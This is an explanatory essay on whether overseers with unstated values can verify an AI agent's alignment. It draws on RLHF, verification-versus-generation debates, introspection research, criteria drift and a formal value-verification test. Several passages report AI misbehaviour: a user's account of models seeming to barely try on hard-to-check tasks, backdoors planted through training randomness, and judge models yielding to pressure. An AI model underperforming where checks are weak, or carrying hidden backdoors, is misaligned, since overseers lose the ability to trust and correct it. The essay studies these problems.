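# Can people who cannot state their values verify that an AI agent shares them?

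## What it means to check an agent against values nobody has written down

Alignment verification means using evidence about an AI agent to decide whether it acts as its overseer's values require. The agent might be a chatbot, a program that writes and runs code, or a robot. The overseer is whoever is responsible for it, such as a user, a company or a regulator. Overseers usually can't write down everything they want, so checking an agent is rarely just a matter of comparing its conduct with a list. In much of AI training and testing, people instead look at what an agent did and judge whether it was good.

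Suppose a company asks a reviewer to read 200 conversations between its AI assistant and members of the public, and she marks eleven as wrong. In one, a man wants help with a letter to a brother he has not spoken to in years, and the assistant writes a good letter that is polite and contains nothing false. But early on the man was asking whether to write at all. He stopped asking a few messages later, and the reviewer thinks the assistant had something to do with that. Her manager wants to know which rule the assistant broke. She can't find one in the company's policy, but she is still fairly sure she was right to mark the eleven conversations as wrong.

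The policy contains the company's explicit values, which a person can write down as rules or as a reward function that gives each outcome a score. The reviewer was using implicit values, which show only in a person's choices and judgments. Brown, Schneider and colleagues introduced this distinction in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021). They also defined the problem formally. Roughly, an agent is aligned if it does as well as possible by the human's own reward function. They described the most general case as the one where human and machine both have only implicit values, and found it so hard that they left many of its questions for later.

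Her eleven verdicts were holistic judgments, meaning that she gave each case one overall verdict without following a fixed procedure. The company could instead have given her a rubric, a written list of items that she scores separately and then combines by a fixed rule, such as one point for accuracy, one for tone and two for leaving the decision with the user. Or it could have used comparative judgment, showing her two conversations at a time and asking which was better. Many such choices can be combined into a ranking.

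Whichever method she uses, the reliability of her judgments is how far judgments of the same case agree across judges or occasions. If she rereads the 200 conversations next month and picks a different eleven, reliability is low. Validity is how far her judgments track what they are meant to measure. If she and a colleague picked the same eleven every time because those were the longest conversations, the judgments would be reliable but nearly worthless. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases she flags, and specificity is the share of good cases she clears. Nobody at the company knows either number, because nobody has an independent list of which conversations were bad.

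### How human choices become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgments like hers to train the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out its modern form, for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, on average in three to five seconds. Those picks trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts which outputs human judges prefer. The agent then trained on the reward model's scores and produced new clips, some of which the contractors also compared. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, though the team saw no clear way to write a reward function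 for one by hand.

The reward model works by giving each clip a score, r, and turning scores into predicted choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers A. The chance rises to about 73% if A is one point ahead and about 95% if it is three points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the choice. Adding five points to every score leaves every prediction the same, so comparisons establish which of two outputs is better but not whether either is acceptable.

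Developers apply the same recipe to language models, using written answers instead of clips. The recipe relies on the belief that "humans can often recognize good outputs when they see them", as Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) put it in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) divided this belief into two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn a user's intentions from feedback accurately enough, and the second is that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They said that success was not guaranteed.

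### Three questions inside one

"Can the reviewer verify the assistant?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least three, and they can have different answers.

A person who cannot state her values may have no stable standard, only a series of reactions. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) found that people's ideas of what counted as a correct result were subjective and changed. A standard can also be stable but belong to only one person. Jafari and colleagues interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated the same chatbot replies, and found that each worked from a coherent clinical philosophy that was incompatible with the others'. In that situation, there may be an answer to whether an agent shares one person's values but none to whether it shares the group's.

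A judge might have a good standard and still misapply it at conversation 150, late in the afternoon. In studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants missed small errors with large effects when they had a long display of the agent's steps to read. One rough way to tell a slip from a shifting standard is to show the judge the case she passed. If she sees that passing it was a mistake, she slipped, but if she now defends it, her standard may have changed.

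Even someone who judges 200 conversations flawlessly has seen only those 200, and the agent may behave differently elsewhere. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers at places like the UK AI Security Institute instead run substitute tests, such as honesty evaluations, and then have to judge how far the results carry over. Test results and behaviour in use can differ widely even with current models. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a user of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic's published assessments would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models, but that in practice the models frequently seemed pretty misaligned. On tasks that are very hard to check, they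 often felt to this user as if they were barely trying. This is one person's holistic judgment, which makes it a fair real-life parallel to the reviewer's eleven conversations.

Verification requires a yes to all three questions, and a strong yes to one can't make up for a no to another. Hiring ten more reviewers averages out occasional mistakes but doesn't show how the assistant would act in situations it has never faced. Choosing a better sample of situations doesn't help if the judge's standard changes from week to week.

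### What speaks for trusting the unwritten standard, and against

The lack of a written rule is not necessarily a defect. People can say whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to specify what makes it a bus, and we still accept their answers. Leike and colleagues were encouraged that machine learning systems had already learned fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples. They added that some intentions may have no precise formulation, in which case a system can learn them only from people's judgments. On this view, the manager is wrong to ask for the rule. A hastily written one, such as "do not influence users' decisions", would rule out many good conversations.

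The manager also has a point, because a judge with no stated standard is very hard to audit. If she had scored against a rubric, a colleague could repeat the scoring and find the item they disagree on. Without one, the colleague can only compare verdicts and see whether they differ. Asking her for reasons may not help much, since people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable. She may also be reacting to something superficial, such as a slightly oily tone, that has little to do with whether the assistant steered anyone.

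Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy when it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks, like spotting the bus, are easy to supervise. On others human judgment is systematically flawed, and they think this is common in research, where whole fields have held on to bad ideas or rejected good ones. Feeling sure is a poor guide to which kind of task one is facing. Physicists, for example, were sure that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, which does not exist.

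### Is verification easier than generation?

So far the comparison has been between recognising good conduct and specifying it. Most of the public argument about AI oversight is about a related question, whether checking work is easier than doing it. This matters because many plans have people checking work they could not have produced. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats easier checking as a condition for such plans to be viable.

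Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI risk, argued that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, since in practical research verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike gave examples of this in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. That is a little less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would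 agree about 62% of the time. Leike also gave counterexamples. For instance, writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is genuine.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) arranges tasks by how hard they are to check relative to how hard they are to solve. A sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long either way, and a new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test. Preparation can make a task easier to check, for instance when someone writes an answer key beforehand. But an answer key is an explicit standard, which a reviewer checking an agent against unwritten values doesn't have. The reviewer also can't rely on everyone agreeing what a good solution is, which is one of Wei's conditions for easy training.

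There is also some evidence of the gap in AI systems when a standard exists. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, three models judged whether each step of their own solutions was correct, and their judgments were compared with those of human annotators. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. However, a model that approved every step without reading it would judge correctly exactly the steps it had got right, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

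John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the optimists' examples are a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a class of mathematical problems called NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is almost certainly easier than solving within that class, but the class was picked for easy checking. His counterexample is a computer program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. A commenter replied that an overseer who gets an unreadable program can send it back and ask for a plainer one. One reply was that this fails against an adversary searching for work that only seems clear. The commenter then suggested using other AI systems as critics, because confirming a flaw is usually easy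 once someone has pointed to it. Another reader objected that however many flaws the critics find, the overseer still has no proof that none are left. Leike had already conceded part of this, noting that someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and that a person reading the training code would miss it without knowing the trick.

Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), addresses unwritten values most directly in this dispute. He claims that most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he did not notice when he bought them. A badly placed screen, for example, makes him bend his neck without noticing, and the ache comes hours later. He expects the same problem when people delegate to AI, because they do not understand what they want or know what to pay attention to. He also says he could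 not write a test for whether a given refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values, since neither his stated values nor the preferences his choices reveal are identical to those values. If he is right, the reviewer may fail to express her values in her choices as well as in rules, and a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would then have learned something other than her values.

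Critics in the comments on that post objected that Wentworth had changed the subject. The original claim was that verification is easier than generation, and he was attacking the claim that verification is easy. Unnoticed faults in a refrigerator matter to the original claim only if building a better one from scratch would be less work than noticing them. Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to block the delegation of alignment work if human survival depends on it and people find it hard to verify. They disagree partly because his critics are weighing what people gain by delegating, which is plainly a lot, while he is weighing the one omission people could not survive.

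According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), verification has become the bottleneck in mathematics because AI systems now write papers much faster than people can referee them. Checking a proof may well take less effort than finding one, but that helps little when a machine finds the proofs and a person has to check them. The paper proposes a stricter automated checker that rejects as many invalid proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a small fixed share of valid ones. In the vocabulary above, it maximises sensitivity while keeping specificity above a set minimum. Mathematicians can measure both because they can settle which proofs were valid.

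Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that the difficulty of evaluation depends on the kind of work, and he expects it to be hardest for questions that people can only think about, with no experiment to run. Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he was more optimistic than ever, partly because researchers can still read and understand what their models produce. He also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's work, but thought researchers could compensate, for example by having models replicate the most interesting results many times. A reader replied that fuzzy judgment can't be separated from other work, because a model makes dozens of small judgment calls whenever it structures a program or decides what to plot, and nobody can realistically double-check them all.

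## What people can and cannot report about their own standards

Many people, like the reviewer who couldn't name the rule behind her eleven verdicts, use standards they cannot state. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He used the term tacit knowledge for what a person knows and uses but cannot fully put into words. His best-known example, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), was that people can pick an acquaintance's face out of a crowd of thousands, yet few can say how they do it. Polanyi thought such knowledge could still be drawn out. The police, he noted, had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A witness who could not have described a nose could recognize the right one and put together a fair likeness of the face.

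Even when someone finds a rule, it isn't always much use. Polanyi noted that a cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Physicists can express this as a formula, but hardly any cyclists know it, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. He thought that, for the same reason, wine tasters and doctors learn much of their skill from examples.

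Cyclists learn of their mistakes by falling off, and someone who greets a stranger as an old friend learns of the error within seconds. The reviewer gets no such correction, so she could have a good standard or none at all.

### Sincere reasons that are wrong

Instead of asking for a rule, her manager might just ask what bothered her about the conversation with the estranged brother. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave a reason to distrust the answer. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it. Psychologists call this confabulation, which *Stranger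 than Fiction* takes to mean answering a question without having the answer and without intending to deceive.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, so they are right only when the real cause is obvious and plausible. In another of their experiments, which is closer to the reviewer's job, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warm or cold. Most who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. In fact, they found these traits irritating because they already disliked him. A reviewer who has come to dislike an assistant for a reason she hasn't noticed could blame its tone in the same way.

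These experiments prove less than people often think. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The stockings were also identical in quality, so position may only have broken a tie. According to *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, later studies disagree about whether people favour items at the edge of a display or avoid them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptics confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the manager much, because whether his reviewer reacted to manipulation or to long conversations is a question about causes.

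The best evidence on the other side is much newer. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main task, people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or traffic noise. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared those reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The figures for homes are above the range of about 0.40 to 0.70 that *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives for earlier research, and the figure for films is within it. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high without them. Other people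 who saw all of someone's choices, and could earn money by guessing the weights, were less accurate than the person who had made the choices. This suggests that people have some knowledge of how they choose beyond what can be inferred from their choices.

So people can often say how much each attribute mattered to them when given a list. The reviewer has no list, and her difficulty is finding out what the attributes are.

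### Running out of reasons

Some people stand by a moral judgment even when they can give no reason for it. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described this in 2000 and called it moral dumbfounding. In their best-known story, a college-age brother and sister sleep together once, using two kinds of contraception. They tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer argued with anyone who objected, mostly by pointing out that no harm was done. At first 20% of people said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did. The other two-thirds still disapproved, and many said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

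Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, think these people had reasons all along but the interviewer had ruled them out. Most participants in their own studies did not believe that the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed, despite what the story stipulated. Someone who kept saying so to an insistent interviewer would have seemed slow or uncooperative. Others may have objected for reasons unrelated to harm, such as that sex between siblings breaks a rule. The researchers could get people to show every sign of dumbfounding, but the same people later took it back. After accounting for each person's beliefs about harm and about right and wrong, they estimated the true rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

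Estimates of how many people cannot give a reason for a moral judgment may be too low if they exclude everyone who agrees with a reason. Agreeing with a reason is weak evidence that the judgment rested on it, particularly if someone else suggested it. A stricter test would check whether people can produce the reason unprompted and whether they apply it to other cases. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) found that 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample admitted to having no reason. The rates rose to 32% and 24% when they included people who wrote only that the act was wrong. The paper also notes that the most cited demonstration of the effect had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and had no direct replication. The effect is probably real, but in a minority of people rather than the two-thirds that Haidt's figures suggest.

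Managers question reviewers in much the way Haidt's interviewer questioned his participants. A manager might point out that the letter was polite, that it contained nothing false, and that the man asked for it. These points are all true, and the reviewer may well go quiet after the third, but her silence would be weak evidence that she had no reason to object.

### When explaining changes the judgment

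Asking people for reasons can also make their judgments worse. *Thinking Too Much* (1991), by Jonathan Schooler and Timothy Wilson, of the stockings study, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated at about 0.55 with a ranking by trained tasters, compared with about 0.11 for students who wrote reasons. Wilson and Schooler proposed that the reasons people can put into words are often not what caused their liking, and that people then adjust their liking to fit those reasons.

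This was a small experiment, and its benchmark is debatable, since a student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't obviously mistaken. A related effect, which concerns Polanyi's own example, has a stronger replication record. Schooler found that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. In 2014, around thirty laboratories repeated that work with a video of a bank robbery. People who described the robber shortly before seeing a line-up were about 16 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had done an unrelated task. When they described him straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the difference was only about four points. Putting a perception into words can therefore interfere with using it, at least for a while, so a company that wants both verdicts and reasons would be wise to collect the verdicts first.

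### Choices that change without anyone noticing

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested these doubts in the kind of work that trains AI systems. The experiment relies on choice blindness, a failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

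Wu recruited 50 people online. Each read 20 short exchanges with an AI system and picked the better of two responses to each. On half of the trials, participants were then shown the response they had selected on a new page and asked to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the other response, labeled as their choice. People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of them noticed none. One person had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped-in answer called Lucifer himself a planet, and this person praised it as specific and accurate.

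The written justifications are more revealing than the headline figure. Language models sorted them by content, followed by a manual check. In 21% of the swaps, people drew on the response in front of them, as with Lucifer. In 34.5%, they drew on the response they had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the page and they had not objected. In another 35.5%, the justification was too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). Nine people who had raised no objections described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

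This is good evidence of weak memory or weak commitment. Participants had read two unfamiliar paragraphs and then saw one of them again with no label. If they thought the two were about equally good, they could easily defend the one they hadn't chosen. But the original choice wasn't necessarily arbitrary, because a person can pick the better answer for a good reason, forget which one it was, and politely defend the other a minute later. The justifications that traced back to the original choice suggest that people often remembered something of it. To find out whether the choices were arbitrary, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again, which the paper leaves to future work.

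Real annotation platforms don't swap people's answers, so 91% is not an error rate for training data. To study the effect of errors, Wu ran a separate experiment, swapping the preferred and rejected labels on a random share of pairs in a public dataset of 160,800 human comparisons and training reward models on the result. A reward model trained on the original labels scores preferred responses higher than rejected ones by some average margin. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved that margin in a small model, while halving it in a larger model took about 33%. Pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs that the model ranks as people did, fell only slightly. In the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%.

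If people prefer answer A to answer B 95% of the time and one label in six is swapped at random, the data will show A winning 80% of the time. Under the formula that turns scores into predicted choices, the gap between A and B shrinks from about 2.9 points to 1.4. A still wins, so accuracy on a pair like this shouldn't change. Swapped labels do more damage in close pairs. When Wu swapped the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, almost none of the signal was left, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Judges are probably least consistent on close pairs, and if so, real errors will be concentrated there.

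Wu also had the corrupted reward models pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. Labels contain no information when half of them are swapped, so, as expected, the picks in that case were no better than random according to a reward model trained on clean labels. But the corrupted model's own scores for its picks rose as the number of candidates grew, because adding candidates can never lower the highest score. A developer who watched only those scores would therefore think the answers were steadily improving.

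Replacing people with language models that score or compare other models' outputs didn't solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models, all older than today's leading ones, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this, but they could reread their earlier reasoning. When the first answer was only a letter, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 52%, though six models still rejected nearly all of them. Social pressure worked far better than false attribution, and the median model gave in 91% of the time when Wu named its choice correctly but said the other response was much better.

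One of Wu's suggested remedies is to have annotators state the rule they are using before they choose. This might make their choices more consistent, but it could also make them worse. Wilson and Schooler asked jam tasters to do something similar, analyzing why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings agreed less with experts' ratings than those of tasters who were not asked for reasons.

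### Standards that move during grading

Besides being hard to report, a reviewer's standard can change while the reviewer is applying it, as Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine practitioners who build products on language models use a tool called EvalGen. In most sessions, the task was to check whether a model had correctly picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

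Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered those criteria by grading. The study called this criteria drift. People added new requirements when they met a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted requirements they already had. Two participants first failed any answer containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Some went back and changed earlier grades. One participant instead twice failed an output that seemed acceptable in order to stay consistent with earlier marks, which would make that person's record look more reliable than their opinions were.

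Drift is good news if people are discovering what they wanted all along, as Polanyi's witness did with the noses, but not if they are fitting their standards to whatever sample is in front of them. Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would settle people's standards, because those standards changed in response to the model's behaviour. They compared this to courts, which never finish settling what a law means because new cases keep arriving.

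In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people wrote down requirements for an AI system's answer, first from the question alone and then after reading three answers. Some of the later additions look like discoveries. For example, a dietitian who saw an answer recommend diets she considered harmful added a requirement to leave them out. Other additions look more like fitting to the answers. None of the experts had asked for a particular visual layout beforehand, but they began to after reading answers with bullet points and headings. Experts, lay people and the language models in the study all drifted towards features that the answers already had. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or something like overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training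 examples. They recommend that experts write their requirements before seeing any output and, if there is money for it, review the outputs afterwards.

To tell discovery from fitting, one could apply the revised standard to new outputs, preferably from a different model. If the standard is a real discovery, it should still help the judge find faults in them, and she should still endorse it when she returns to her old cases. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether the requirements from either stage led to more reliable scores. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that finding requirements in the outputs isn't enough for numerical scoring. The requirements must also distinguish each score from the next and together cover every case, including unusual ones.

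Drift also makes progress hard to measure. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) examines a research-idea generator that its developers tuned to one round of human ratings. If a second round of ratings is higher, the ideas may have improved or the raters' standards may have changed. The study uses a set of control ideas to estimate the change in standards and correct for it. An overseer could do the same by mixing a few old conversations into each new batch.

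The proper-noun example is the worrying one for verification. Those two participants relaxed their standard because the model kept failing it. They may have been right to, since the original could have been too strict. But an agent that passes because its judge has got used to its failures has not met the judge's original standard.

### Three readings of a standard nobody can state

These findings don't show what the reviewer is relying on when she says that a conversation was wrong but can't say why. She may have a stable standard that she can't identify, she may be forming a standard when someone asks, or she may have several standards that conflict. Each possibility predicts a different pattern of judgments if she reviews the conversation about the brother ten times over a year, mixed in with others so that she doesn't recognise it.

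If her standard is stable but hidden, she'll flag the conversation nearly every time, whether it comes first or last in the batch and however the company words the question. When she doesn't flag it, she'll admit the slip once she sees it. Verification is easiest in this case, because an analyst can try to recover the standard from her decisions. The accurate self-reports that Morris and colleagues found fit this case best.

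If people construct their standards when asked, their verdicts will depend on how the question is worded. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found one annotator who rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, but rated a paraphrase of it 0. This was an extreme case. Across 281 comparisons between prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

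Constructed standards can look orderly, which makes them hard to spot. The lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020) covers both the stockings study and work by Dan Ariely and colleagues on "coherent arbitrariness". Ariely's students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for various goods, and those with high numbers bid far more. Yet nearly all of them bid more for a keyboard than for a trackball, so the ranking made sense even though an irrelevant number had influenced the prices. Later replication attempts have mostly found weaker effects. If annotators behave at all similarly, their comparisons between outputs deserve more trust than their scores out of 100.

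On this reading, the agent had no answer to match until someone asked the question. Whoever chooses the wording, the order and the examples partly determines the standard, and that could include the agent itself if it explains its own work to the judge. The overseer can still fix those conditions in advance and treat the outcome as a decision, roughly like a jury's verdict, but the outcome does not measure values that already existed.

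If the reviewer has several conflicting standards, her verdicts will jump between a few positions, and she'll have a good reason for each. One of Ghafouri and colleagues' annotators rated the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and then at 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the researchers suspect that the score depended on which reading came to mind. They classify this case as a constructed preference, but it fits conflict at least as well. It would help to ask the reviewer narrower questions, such as whether the assistant did what the man last asked for and, separately, whether it talked him out of his doubts. If both answers stay the same while her overall verdict changes, she has two standards and no settled way of weighing them. An overseer can then check the agent against each standard, but somebody has to decide which matters more, and further testing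 of the agent won't settle that.

A fourth possibility is that she has no view at all. An annotator in the same study rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and they hardly matter for a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 inconsistent repeat ratings as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed. They chose those 44 for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. The classification also depended partly on content, so it is unsurprising that greetings were classified as non-attitudes.

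Adding annotators won't necessarily cancel out the inconsistency. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

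The repeat rate alone can't separate these readings. A reviewer who flags the conversation seven times out of ten could be careless with a hidden standard, sensitive to the wording, or torn between two standards. To tell which, the company has to vary something between repeats, such as the wording, the order or the question itself, and check whether the verdict changes. Ghafouri and colleagues think that repeating even a small subset of items would be informative. The stockings study shows why the repeats should vary, since a shopper who always takes the right-hand pair will give the same answer every time until someone rearranges the stockings.

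## Building a test from choices instead of a stated reward

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum tried to build a test of an AI agent's values with as few questions as possible, much as a driving examiner picks a few manoeuvres that a bad driver would probably get wrong. They started with a human who can write down a reward function, and then replaced that function with the human's choices. A reviewer who can't state their values can't write down a reward function, but the test built from choices uses nearly all of the same methods as the test built from a reward function.

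### What the agent has to achieve

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a state is a full description of the situation the agent is in. Let V(s) be the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and V*(s) the most that any policy could expect from there. Both count rewards by the human's reward function, whatever the agent itself is pursuing. The agent is ε-value aligned if

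V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε, for every state s

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest loss the human will accept. If ε is zero, the agent has to do as well as possible from every starting point. The standard is demanding because a good average isn't enough to pass. An assistant that handles 199 conversations perfectly and one terribly will fail unless ε is large enough to cover the loss from the terrible one.

Brown and colleagues look for the shortest set of questions that keeps two error rates below limits the tester chooses. A pass counts as a positive, so the false-positive rate is the chance that a misaligned agent passes, and the false-negative rate is the chance that an aligned agent fails. A hospital buying a system to set drug doses would want almost no false positives, even if that meant rejecting some good systems.

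### How one choice narrows down the reward

A short test can work only if each answer carries information about situations that the test leaves out. Brown and colleagues get this from two assumptions. They assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it acts to get as much as it can of its own reward. They also assume that the human's reward and the agent's are weighted sums of the same features, though perhaps with different weights:

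R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

For a car, the features φ might be its speed and its distance from the car in front, and each weight w measures how much its feature matters.

A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through. Adding up each feature along trajectory A gives a list of totals, Φ(A). Someone with weights w prefers A to B when

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results. With two features, every possible pair of weights is a point on a sheet of paper. The choice between A and B draws a straight line through the origin, and the answer shows which side of the line the weights are on. Another choice draws another line. After several choices only a wedge is left, or a many-sided cone if there are more than two features.

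When the tester knows the human's weights, she can work out which cuts matter. In each state, she compares the best action with every inferior one, and each comparison gives a cut. An agent whose weights satisfy all the cuts will behave optimally by the human's standards. Brown and colleagues call the region of such weights the aligned reward polytope (a polytope is a shape with flat sides). Even a small world produces many cuts, but most of them exclude only weights that other cuts already exclude. The tester can find and discard these redundant cuts with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum within linear limits.

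The surviving cuts form the test. If the agent can show its weights, the tester only has to check that they lie inside the region. If it can only answer questions, she asks one preference question for each surviving cut. A rational agent with the same features whose weights lie outside the region will get at least one question wrong, so no misaligned agent of that kind passes.

### Two questions on an island

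Brown and colleagues illustrate this with an agent crossing a small island. The human's reward is +50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each land square and −50 for each water square. Two preference questions are enough to test the agent: whether it would rather reach the goal than wander over more land, and whether it would rather walk on land than go through the water.

In this example, the trip ends only at the goal, late rewards count as much as early ones, and crossing a water square never saves more than four land squares. The table lists the scores of four possible routes for the human and for two agents with different weights for goal, land and water.

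| Route | Human (+50, −1, −50) | Agent A (+10, −2, −9) | Agent B (+50, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: 2 land, then goal | 48 | 6 | 48 |
| Wandering: 6 land, then goal | 44 | −2 | 44 |
| Walking round: 5 land, then goal | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Shortcut: 1 land, 1 water, then goal | −1 | −1 | 48 |

The human prefers the direct route over wandering, and walking around the water over taking the shortcut through it. Agent A has the same two preferences, so it passes, even though its reward values are very different from the human's. Agent B also prefers the direct route over wandering, but it fails because it can't tell water from land and takes the shortcut.

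The wandering question shows that land has a negative weight, and the shortcut question shows that a water square is more than four times as bad as a land square. An agent that passes both will take the shortest dry route, which is all the human wants on this island. The weight of the goal cancels out because all four routes reach it. An agent that gives the goal a negative weight could therefore pass too, but it would still walk straight there, because every square adds a penalty until it arrives.

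That pass is valid only for this map. On a bigger island where crossing one water square avoids six land squares, the human would still walk, but Agent A would swim because it loses 9 points for the water square and 12 for the six land squares.

### Replacing the formula with a person

For a reviewer who has no weights to start from, Brown and colleagues collect her choices between pairs of trajectories and infer a probability distribution over the weights she might have. Weights that make her choices likely get more of the probability. They then drop questions whose answers follow from the others and ask the agent the rest. The reviewer never has to state a rule, but the agent still has an explicit reward function, so it can compare any two trajectories it is shown.

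They tried this in a simulated driving task. With a simulated human making the choices, the tests told aligned agents from misaligned ones with up to 100% accuracy, and one perfect test kept only six of 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 choices brought little gain. In a pilot with real human labels, accuracy was 72%.

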